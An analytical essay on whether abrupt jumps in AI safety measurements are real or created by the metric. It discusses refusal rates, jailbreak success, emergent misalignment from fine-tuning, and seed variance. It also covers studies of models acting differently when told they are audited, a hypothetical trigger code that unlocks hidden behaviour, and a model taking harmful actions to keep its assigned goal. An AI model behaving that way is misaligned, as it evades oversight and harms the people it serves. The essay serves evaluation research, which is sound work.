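Claude Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was less than 5 percentage points higher on Anthropic's chat site than for the model alone, but failures fell from about 53 per 1,000 prompts to 5, which raised the log-odds of a harmless response by 2.5. OpenAI's cybersecurity refusal rate rose by 32.5 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but the log-odds of refusal rose by only 2.0. Measured in log-odds, Anthropic's standing instructions changed the same model's results more than a new generation changed OpenAI's. The tests measure different things, so this doesn't show which company's models are safer.

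Log-odds also magnify noise near 100%. Suppose an old model fails on 5 of 1,000 prompts and a new one fails on 2. The rate rises from 99.5% to 99.8%, an improvement of 0.9 in log-odds, but the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 2.6, so the new model might be no better.

Rounding and the judge's false positives also obscure differences between scores near 100%. A developer that rounds to whole percentages would report 100% for both a model that scores 99.6% and one that scores 99.99%, although the second fails 40 times less often. Readers could check for real progress more easily if system cards gave the number of failures, the number of prompts and the judge's error rates.

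Comparing two model generations gives only one difference, so even perfect measurement couldn't show whether progress had suddenly sped up. Comparing several generations could show this, but not whether model size or training caused it.

### Predicting the largest model

A stronger test of whether a jump is real is to fit a trend to all but the largest model and publish a prediction, with an error range, before testing the largest. If the result falls within the range, the change was predictable, however steep it looks as a percentage. If it falls well outside, and neither the judge nor the settings changed, the largest model's behavior changed in a way that the smaller models' results did not indicate.

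Pal's figures allow a rough test, after the fact, of whether results from smaller models predict the result for the largest. A straight line through the log-odds of the attack success rate (ASR) for the two smaller Llama models predicts an ASR of 22% for the largest, and the actual rate was 17.4%. For Qwen2.5, the same method predicts 33%, but the actual rate was 12.6%. The 95% ranges, which allow only for sampling error in the two smaller models, are 10% to 43% for Llama and 25% to 43% for Qwen. The prediction therefore holds for Llama, though its range is very wide, and fails for Qwen, where the actual rate is below the range.

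Using log-odds instead of percentages barely changes the predictions here, because the smaller models' rates lie in the middle of the scale, where the two methods nearly agree. Straight lines through the percentages predict 20% for Llama and 34% for Qwen. The choice would matter much more if the smaller models had rates near 0% or 100%.

A line fitted to two models always passes through both, so this version can't estimate how much models scatter around the trend. A proper test needs at least four or five smaller sizes, all with the same post-training data, decoding, judge and number of attempts. Pythia has enough sizes but no refusal training, so researchers would have to add the same training to every model. They should also check that the fitted trend predicts better than assuming the largest model will behave like the second largest.

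A failed prediction wouldn't prove a jump, since a smooth curve that bends beyond the fitted range would also cause a miss. Researchers could tell the two apart by training models of intermediate sizes. If the change is smooth, the difference between neighbouring models will shrink as their sizes get closer, but if there is a real jump, two neighbours will still differ by nearly the full amount, however close in size they are.

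## Jumps that remain on a continuous measure

The best evidence for abrupt changes that the metric didn't create comes from experiments on abilities such as answering exam questions, using models with no refusal training. Evidence from refusal training and harmful fine-tuning is newer and less clear.

### A threshold in training loss

Size is a crude measure of how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on a lot of text can match a larger one trained on less. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* therefore plots performance against *pre-training loss*, the average loss per token in the first and largest stage of training. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text.

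Models with the same loss got about the same scores on twelve benchmarks, whatever their size. On eight of these, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU (a set of exam questions), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and school maths problems in English and Chinese.

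For the two exam benchmarks, Du and colleagues also measured two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. Both began to beat random guessing at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score had already been improving before that point, but not because the models knew any answers. Summed over four options, it averages 1.5 for a model that puts all its probability on option A every time, and 0.75 for one that gives every option 25%. Neither model uses the question, so only scores below 0.75 are evidence of ability.

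The same reasoning casts doubt on one of the original rescoring experiments, in which jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues estimate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on those tasks, although they had to guess how the published scores were scaled. If they are right, the smooth curve mostly shows small models becoming less overconfident, and the ability still appears only in the largest model.

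No model with a loss above 2.2 beats random guessing on any of the three measures, and below 2.2 scores climb gradually rather than jump. The result is therefore better evidence that an ability can be unpredictable than that it can appear suddenly, because someone who saw only the models above 2.2 would have little basis for predicting where the ability would appear.

Replacing size with loss also changes what a size threshold means. For a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

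L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. If an ability appears below a loss of η, the model needs at least

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. Suppose η is 2.2, L∞ is 1.7, N₀ is 1 billion and α is 0.3. The ability then appears at about 10 billion parameters. If more training text lowers L∞ to 1.6, it appears at about 5.5 billion. Two model families can therefore have different size thresholds for an ability that depends on the same loss.

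The threshold of 2.2 applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens. The continuous measures cover only the two exam benchmarks. Du and colleagues scored the maths problems by exact match, so the mirage critique still applies to those results. Even on the exams, part of the bend may come from models learning the multiple-choice format, which is a real but narrow change.

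Pre-training loss is unlikely to predict refusals in the same way, because models learn to refuse mainly in post-training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tested successive versions of the open model OLMo on 60 harmful prompts. The version with only pre-training rarely refused, while all four post-trained versions refused nearly every prompt. If refusal has a threshold, it may depend on the amount or kind of post-training.

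### Training runs that split into two groups

Chance during training can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. A random seed determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples, so runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed.

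To check whether exact-match scoring had caused the split, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous error score. For each answer, they took the loss on the token the model found hardest, and then averaged over all answers:

error = average of max(−ln p₁, −ln p₂, …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the correct tokens, each computed with the correct tokens before it. If a model gives four digits of an answer a probability of 0.99 and the fifth 0.05, the worst loss is 3.0. Raising the fifth probability to 0.20 lowers it to 1.6, although the model would still usually get the answer wrong. This score can therefore detect progress that exact match misses, but the runs still formed two groups.

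Zhao and colleagues also found two groups using ordinary negative log-likelihood, a continuous score that might have shown less of a split because it is less harsh than judging by the worst token. They randomly reset the last layers in 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained each copy on news articles mixed with 10% exam questions. One group scored near 0% because it didn't answer in the required format, while the other scored 25% or more. The distribution of loss on the exam questions also had more than one peak (p < 0.001), although that of the training loss had only one. With the same mixture, all the copies of a model three times as large reached about 25% or more. Resetting a few layers takes much less compute than training 80 models from scratch, but it is only a rough substitute.

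If runs fall into two groups, the average score at each size is

average = s × H + (1 − s) × F,

where s is the share of runs in the successful group, H is that group's average score and F is the other group's. The average can change a lot even if H and F stay the same.

Suppose the publisher of detective novels trains many copies of its assistant at each of four sizes. Successful copies refuse 90% of questions about endings, and unsuccessful ones refuse 10%.

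| Model | Share of successful copies | Average refusal rate | Most common refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 20% | 26% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 42% | 10% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| 4 (largest) | 80% | 74% | 90% |

The average rises by 16 points at every step, but the most common result jumps by 80 points between models 2 and 3. If the publisher trained only one copy per size, it would have a 54% chance of seeing a single 80-point jump somewhere in the series and a 39% chance of seeing the refusal rate fall at least once as size increased.

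The addition results followed this pattern. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly changed more gradually. However, the successful group appeared suddenly when the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. There seems to be a minimum size for learning this task, but it is smaller than the size at which a typical run succeeds.

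The average can jump too, if the share of successful runs changes quickly. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions. The examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order, and other sentences in the training data favoured one or the other. When 10% of those sentences favoured the correct rule, average accuracy on new sentences jumped from near 0% to 80%, because most runs had switched to that rule, though some still scored 0%.

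That jump came from a change in training data rather than model size. When Zhao and colleagues varied size instead, using data that mostly favoured the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models usually did better, though individual runs were harder to predict.

Refusal training could produce a similar split if its examples fit more than one rule. A model might learn to refuse dangerous requests, or only suspiciously worded requests, and the difference would show up mainly under jailbreaks. This is speculation, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test it.

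Two groups would also make it harder to test whether a jump shrinks when researchers train models of intermediate sizes. Two models of the same size could differ by the full amount of the jump, so researchers would need several runs at each size. If 10% of runs succeed, five runs will all fail 59% of the time, and researchers would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

### Abrupt change during fine-tuning

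Some claims of sudden change concern a single model during further training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

Other researchers have described the change as a *phase transition*, the physics term for an abrupt reorganisation such as water turning to steam. Physicists identify one by measuring an *order parameter*, a quantity that describes the state of the whole system. In language models, whether a change looks sudden may again depend on the quantity chosen. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a sudden change in the vocabulary of a tiny model trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. The change didn't appear in the loss. But one of the paper's measures counts correctly spelled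 words, and a word is correct only if every letter is, so exact-match scoring could have contributed to the change.

Two studies from 2025 presented evidence for a transition in emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp change between aligned and misaligned behaviour, and a sudden turn in the direction that training moved the model's parameters. Arnold and Lörch divided the transition into different kinds of behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Arnold and Lörch found alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last, after style and persona. An abrupt change in a model's overall output may therefore be a poor indication of when the model becomes harmful.

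Schreiber and Goldstein tracked alignment directly with a graded score. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two seeds for each. A language model rated 720 responses from each fine-tuned model on a scale of 0 to 10, and they compared the average ratings of the two versions. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap between the averages stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then widened sharply.

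The scale of the ratings may have exaggerated that change, although no pass/fail cut-off produced it. If the log-odds of a harmful response rise steadily from a very low level, the average rating will barely move at first and then fall quickly. The log-odds at each step would show whether the change was still abrupt.

The significance test also makes the size threshold in their results look sharper than the scores do. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three others did so with one seed. One of the two was Qwen3-235B, but its average gap (1.1 points) was smaller than that of Llama-3.1-70B (1.5 points). Llama didn't count as consistently misaligned because its gap of 0.99 with one seed wasn't statistically significant, while Qwen's smallest gap, 1.02, was.

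The timing of the change also varies between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) likewise found that misalignment began at widely different points across seeds during reinforcement learning, and that averaging the runs hid these differences. Averaging can also hide real jumps, because if five runs each jump at a different step, their average rises in five smaller jumps.

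### A challenge to the phase transition

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could switch back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also in the opposite order. At regular intervals, they sampled 50 responses to each of eight harmless questions and had a language model judge the responses.

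Training on risky advice quickly made the model misaligned. Only 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to reverse most of the effect, and a second round of risky advice did not make the model misaligned again. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again, so the apparent switch had depended on answer length.

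This is a reason to check other reports of fast recovery for the same problem. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed misalignment caused by insecure code. That effect may well be real, since Rao and colleagues used different data and didn't test this case.

They also looked for the sudden turn in the parameters that Turner and colleagues had reported. At each point in training, they compared the direction the parameters had moved over the previous five steps with the direction they moved over the next five. A turn appeared at around step 200 in the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment. Later phases had many smaller turns, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

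These results weaken the claim that a reproducible phase transition inside the model causes misalignment, but they don't show that the behaviour changes smoothly. Rao and colleagues counted a response as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so these cut-offs could have created jumps in their curves. They also tested only one model.

Emergent misalignment differs from a failure to refuse. Rao and colleagues' models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but their responses to the harmful requests in StrongREJECT hardly changed. A phase transition in emergent misalignment would therefore be weak evidence for one in refusals.

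*GradShield* (2026) measured refusals more directly while fine-tuning was removing them. At first, the most probable opening token was usually "I", as in "I cannot". It switched to "Sure" within about 10 to 15 steps for Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, and 20 to 25 steps for Llama-2. The switch was fast, but tracking only the most probable token imposes the same threshold as greedy decoding, so the probability of "Sure" could have risen steadily until it overtook that of "I".

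### How much refusal training varies between runs

In the largest study of this question, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters, pre-trained on 25 datasets with three seeds per dataset. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, to produce 150 models. Each of these answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A classifier labelled the responses, and the main measure was the share that weren't refusals.

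A model's average non-refusal rate typically differed by 3.44 percentage points from the average for its pre-training dataset. Chang and colleagues don't report a split into two groups, and a large gap between two such groups is unlikely with so little variation. If the models trained on each dataset were divided evenly between two groups, the groups would be only about 7 points apart. If one model in ten belonged to the second group, they could be about 11 points apart. Both gaps are far smaller than the one in the grammar experiment, where some runs scored 0% and others 100%.

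The classifier often missed refusals, so the 3.44 points may be inaccurate. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which fell to 27.8% after a correction based on human labels. If 3.44 is roughly right, the difference between one model at each of two sizes has a standard error of about 4.9 points from training alone, so a difference of less than about 10 points could easily be due to chance.

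At a rate of about 50%, 3.44 points is roughly 0.14 in log-odds. Chance differences of that size in each model would typically make the two slopes in Pal's Qwen2.5 results differ by only about 0.3, but they differed by 1.2. Random variation between training runs is therefore unlikely to explain the bend in those results, provided that larger models vary no more than these did. Differences in how the developer trained each size remain a possible explanation.

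Models differed much more in which jailbreaks worked on them than in their average rate. When two models shared a pre-training run and differed only in the seed for safety training, their rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.98. With separate pre-training runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.81. The most effective of 91 jailbreak types was the same in 67% of pairs that shared a pre-training run, but in only 27% of pairs that didn't. A jump on one jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence than a jump in the average over many.

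Reusing the same seed doesn't remove this variation. Chang and colleagues repeated one pre-training run twice with its original seed, but small differences in the processors' arithmetic led to different models. After safety training, models from these repeated runs had a correlation of 0.84, barely higher than for runs with a new seed.

Smaller studies suggest that the variation depends on the training and the measure:

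| Study | Training | Seeds | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* | Fine-tuning on harmless data | 5 | Up to 9 points in harmful compliance |
| *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) | Several rounds of fine-tuning | 3 | Standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points in ASR |
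| *Safety for Whom?* (2026) | Refusal training | 2 | Up to 4 points in refusal of political requests and 8 in over-refusal |

Two or three seeds are too few to rule out separate groups. If each run is equally likely to fall in either of two groups, three runs will all fall in the same group 25% of the time.

Many studies have only one run per condition. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) used one seed in most of its experiments because more would have cost too much. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) warns that error bars calculated from individual test results can be too narrow, because they treat results from the same training run as independent, so it also compares whole runs, with four or five per condition.

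Computing time is the main obstacle to repeating this work on larger models. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier study that trained ten models of 7 billion parameters, each taking about 15,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips. Pal's Qwen2.5 results fall most steeply between 7 and 72 billion parameters, where repeated runs would take far more processor time.

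## Behaviours that are discrete in themselves

Some events, such as the publisher's assistant emailing a novel's ending to a reviewer, either happen or don't, even if their probability changes smoothly. A pass/fail score describes such an event well, but it doesn't show whether there were warning signs beforehand.

A claim of a sudden jump can be about a model's probabilities, its observed behaviour or the consequences. Suppose the publisher lets four sizes of its assistant answer reviewers' emails, and the log-odds of giving away the ending are −3, −1, 1 and 3, from smallest to largest. The log-odds rise in equal steps, which takes the probability from 5% to 95%. Under greedy decoding, the behaviour jumps, because the two smaller models never reveal the ending and the two larger ones always do. Under sampling, if 100 reviewers ask, even the smallest model has a 99% chance of telling at least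 one of them. Since one reviewer is enough to put the ending on the internet, the consequences hardly depend on size.

The mirage critique concerns the probabilities. Showing that they change smoothly doesn't refute a claim that behaviour or consequences change abruptly.

### Greedy decoding in a deployed system

If the publisher installs its assistant in bookshop kiosks that always use greedy decoding, customers experience the same jump that appears in a greedy test. The log-odds of complying still change gradually with model size. A developer with access to the token probabilities can see the log-odds approach zero before the response flips, but customers see only refusals until then.

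Howard and colleagues used a model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict whether its greedy response would be a refusal. In all seven models they tested, the predictor ranked a random refused prompt above a random answered one more than 99% of the time. However, it predicts the response of the same model, and forecasting what a larger model will do is a different problem.

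Greedy decoding also seems to be uncommon in deployment. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* that deployed agents almost never use it. For most products, then, a jump that appears only under greedy decoding is produced by the test, and users don't see it.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling may have little effect on average rates. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusals, retested six models with greedy decoding and got nearly the same results as at a temperature of 0.7. This can be consistent with *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which describes prompts that look safe under greedy decoding but produce harm in 1% to 10% of samples. If a tenth of the prompts get a safe greedy response but have a 5% chance of producing harm when sampled, sampling raises the overall rate of harm by only half a percentage point. An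 increase that small is easy to miss in a benchmark but serious for a product with millions of users.

### An agent that acts or doesn't

Agents can send messages, delete files and transfer money, and often nobody can undo these actions. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates agents mainly by the actions they execute, not by what they write. An agent fails if it replies "I can't share that" and then sends the file.

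Their benchmark sorts each run into one of five outcomes: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal, or inconclusive. Runs average 14.7 turns, and some fail only after several safe steps. Scoring actions as pass or fail doesn't necessarily produce a large gap between model sizes. The unsafe completion rate was 38% for Gemma 3 12B and 29% for Gemma 3 27B, a difference of 0.4 in log-odds, although two sizes are too few to show the shape of a trend.

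Asif and colleagues also include cases in which a permission expires during the run. Suppose the publisher's assistant is allowed to send a manuscript to a film studio until Friday, and is just as likely to send it on Saturday. Its probabilities haven't changed, but sending the manuscript has abruptly become a leak because the permission has expired.

The probability of each action varies continuously. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) measures this probability from the next-token probabilities of an agent that can call one of 16 tools or reply to the user. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the log-probability that the model's first token opens a tool call. This measure misses calls that begin later in the response, so the study generates full responses to measure actual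 rates.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested how well such a probability predicts the action. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 252 dilemmas in which it could keep an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. The model first chose between harm and refusal with a single token, then called a tool to act. To learn what followed each choice, they also inserted the token themselves. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful token and 3% of the time after the refusal token. If w is the probability of choosing harm, then

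P(harmful action) ≈ 0.034 + 0.947w.

In this setting, the continuous measure predicts the discrete action almost perfectly, but the setting is artificial because the model has just committed to one of two options. When Jaipersaud and Creager placed 94 of the dilemmas in short fictional scenarios, the log-odds of choosing harm fell by roughly 7. According to their fitted line, a dilemma with even odds in the bare version would have about a 0.05% probability of the model choosing harm in the scenario. The two versions ranked the dilemmas fairly similarly (rank correlation 0.69), so the bare version helps to find the riskiest cases, but it gives a poor estimate of how often harm occurs.

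In the same scenarios, the model chose harm 48% of the time when it described its next action in a sentence and 74% of the time when it had to call a tool. Testers who only ask a model what it would do could therefore underestimate how often it chooses harm when using tools.

In the most realistic version, the agent had to find the relevant facts in a mailbox. It took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs, but mostly because 84% of runs ended without either harm or refusal. Among the runs that reached a decision, about 18% were harmful. A larger model might be better at reading the mailbox. If it reached a decision in every run, its harmful rate would rise from 2.8% to about 18% with no change in its preferences. This estimate is rough, because the extra decisions could involve different dilemmas, and the judge agreed with a human check on only 25 of 30 runs. The study also covers a single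 model, so it can't show how any of these probabilities change with size.

Lin and colleagues look for unlikely actions by searching the tree of possible runs instead of sampling a few. Their safety score is meant to be the probability that a run is safe, counting only runs that aren't too improbable. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 0.88 on prompts where it and three other models had all behaved safely under greedy decoding, so the search found risks that the usual test had missed. However, the paper defines the score by probability in one place and as a share of the explored runs in another. A simple share would exaggerate the risk, because the search deliberately favours unsafe branches.

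A warning can also come just before the action. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal state how risky its next tool call would be. The classifiers recognised 49 of 69 high-risk calls by GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 by Gemma. Such warnings could stop some harmful actions, but the classifiers missed about 30% of the high-risk calls, and the warnings come too late to inform a decision about building the model.

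### A procedure that needs every step

Some harmful instructions are useless if any step is wrong. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, one commenter says that an AI that can design 90% of a pathogen might be tolerable, while one that can design 100% would be catastrophic. As with exact match, accuracy per step improves smoothly while the success rate rises much more steeply.

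How steeply the danger rises also depends on the user's skill. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently. At 80% accuracy per step, a user who can't fix any mistakes succeeds 11% of the time, while one who can find and fix a single mistake succeeds 38% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the figures are 35% and 74%. An expert can therefore be dangerous with a weaker model than a novice would need, and a single pass/fail score can't describe the risk from both users.

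Accuracy per step may be hard to measure in advance because, as Windows on Theory points out, people may not know how to divide a complex task into predictable parts before they have solved it. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, avoid dividing the task by hand. They give a model an expert's solution and measure, token by token, how closely the model's predictions match it. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps once it has read the earlier ones.

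They used these measures to forecast benchmark accuracy later in a training run, over an 18-fold increase in computation, with about half the error of existing methods. The tasks were ordinary, and the method needs a good solution to start from. To use it on a dangerous procedure, testers would need the instructions they want to keep out of circulation. If nobody has a working procedure yet, testers have nothing to compare the model with.

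### A response that needs a trigger

A model can also behave safely on every ordinary prompt and unsafely when the prompt contains a particular word or code. The jump is then between prompts rather than between model sizes. For example, the publisher's assistant might learn to reveal a novel's ending whenever a prompt contains a distributor's six-digit order code, because its training data accidentally included that code next to the endings of novels.

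In four sizes of the assistant, the log-odds of revealing the ending might be −6, −2, 2 and 6 with the code and −15 without it. Someone who knows the code could follow the trend and predict the behaviour of the larger models, but the four models would look equally safe to everyone else. A tester who tried 1,000 random codes would have a 0.1% chance of including the right one, and sampling more responses to ordinary questions wouldn't help.

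A search for the code is more likely to succeed if near misses also affect the model's output. If five correct digits slightly raise the probability of the behaviour, the tester can keep the digits that help and change the others. If only the exact code has any effect, the tester can't use the outputs to guide the search, and reading the training data may be more useful. The consequences can also change abruptly long after release, when somebody posts the code online, even though the model is the same.

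Being watched can similarly act as a trigger. *Stochastic CHAOS* compared prompts that told a model a safety team was auditing it with prompts that didn't. The difference in harmful behaviour was often much larger when responses were sampled than when only the most likely response was used, so greedy testing could miss it. Testers know what this trigger might be and can measure its effect, which they can't do for an unknown code.

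Some attacks work only if the model can understand the request, so they may start to work only above a certain model size.

### Exact success and early warning

Wei replies to the mirage critique that people want exact success on many tasks, such as computing a sum. Havlík (2025) makes a philosophical version of the point in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* He argues that whether a model has acquired an ability does not depend on the metric researchers use, and he thinks the debate about metrics misses what emergence is.

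Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny that exact success can matter. They recommend continuous metrics mainly for forecasting, and say that anyone who prefers a pass/fail metric may need much more data. They knew of no study on whether human judgement has thresholds. Wei agrees that a smooth measure would be very significant if it predicted the pass/fail score, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

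The argument therefore depends on prediction. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the critique doesn't explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement or when, so the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense. A LessWrong commenter asked what the new metrics had been used to predict correctly in the two and a half years since the paper. Another commenter, replying to an earlier version of this objection, had said that partial credit is a natural idea and predicted that the same metrics would keep showing smooth progress on most benchmarks. Even if that prediction is correct, it is little help in working out when a model will pass a particular test.

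Later work has partly answered Wei's question. Patel and colleagues, for example, made forecasts, although they also cite a finding that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark scores extrapolate reliably. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* shows that the choice of precursor also matters. In its small models, training loss predicted the order in which runs would acquire an ability as well as the internal precursor did, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, compared with 975 for the internal precursor.

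The precursor could also give false alarms. In an artificial language designed to make the precursor useful for another purpose, it appeared in all ten runs where the model could not acquire the ability. Requiring a behavioural sign as well removed the false alarms and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. A precursor of refusal or jailbreak success would need the same kind of check on models that never develop the behaviour.

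*Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the mirage paper and expresses confidence that people would see AI trickery coming in plenty of time to stop it. That confidence goes well beyond the evidence, because a precursor gives warning only if someone knows what to measure, and nobody knows what to measure when the trigger is unknown.

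Applied to refusals, Wei's point holds for only some requests. The publisher suffers no harm if the assistant almost names a novel's murderer and then stops, but a strong hint may spoil half the book. A pass/fail score suits a request for a password better than a request for advice, where partial help can do partial harm.

The critics' answer works better for refusals than for arithmetic in one respect. A compliance probability can be used directly if the deployed system samples its responses, whereas an edit distance still has to be converted into a chance of getting the whole sum right. Researchers would still have to forecast that probability for a model that doesn't exist yet. The evidence that they can do this is weak, and the forecast from Pal's two smaller Qwen2.5 models was far off.

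### Fixed limits on deployment

A fixed limit on deployment, like a judge's cut-off, can turn a smooth change in the rate into an abrupt decision. Suppose the publisher releases an assistant only if it gives away the ending in at most 1% of tests, and the true rates for four sizes are 0.5%, 0.8%, 1.2% and 2%. The publisher should release the two smaller models and hold back the two larger ones. The log-odds rise by 0.4 to 0.5 at every step, so the models change no more abruptly between the second size and the third than between the other sizes.

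The consequences don't jump at the limit either. Over a million requests, the second model would give away about 8,000 endings and the third about 12,000. The change from "safe enough" to "not safe enough" comes from the publisher's rule. The publisher may still have good reasons for a fixed limit, since a rule that everyone knows in advance is harder to relax when a release is late.

Chance can also change the decision. If the publisher tests each model with 1,000 independent requests and allows up to 10 failures, the second model will fail the test about 18% of the time, and the third will pass about 35% of the time. About one time in 16, the publisher would hold back the safer model and release the riskier one.

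A smooth trend can predict the decision before the publisher pays for the larger model. A straight line through the log-odds of the two smallest models predicts a rate of 1.3% for the third, which is over the limit. But if such forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the likely range is 0.9% to 1.9%, and the model could still pass. The publisher can be much more confident about the fourth model only if the trend continues, so it would do better to start extra safety training when the forecast nears the limit than to wait for a failed test.
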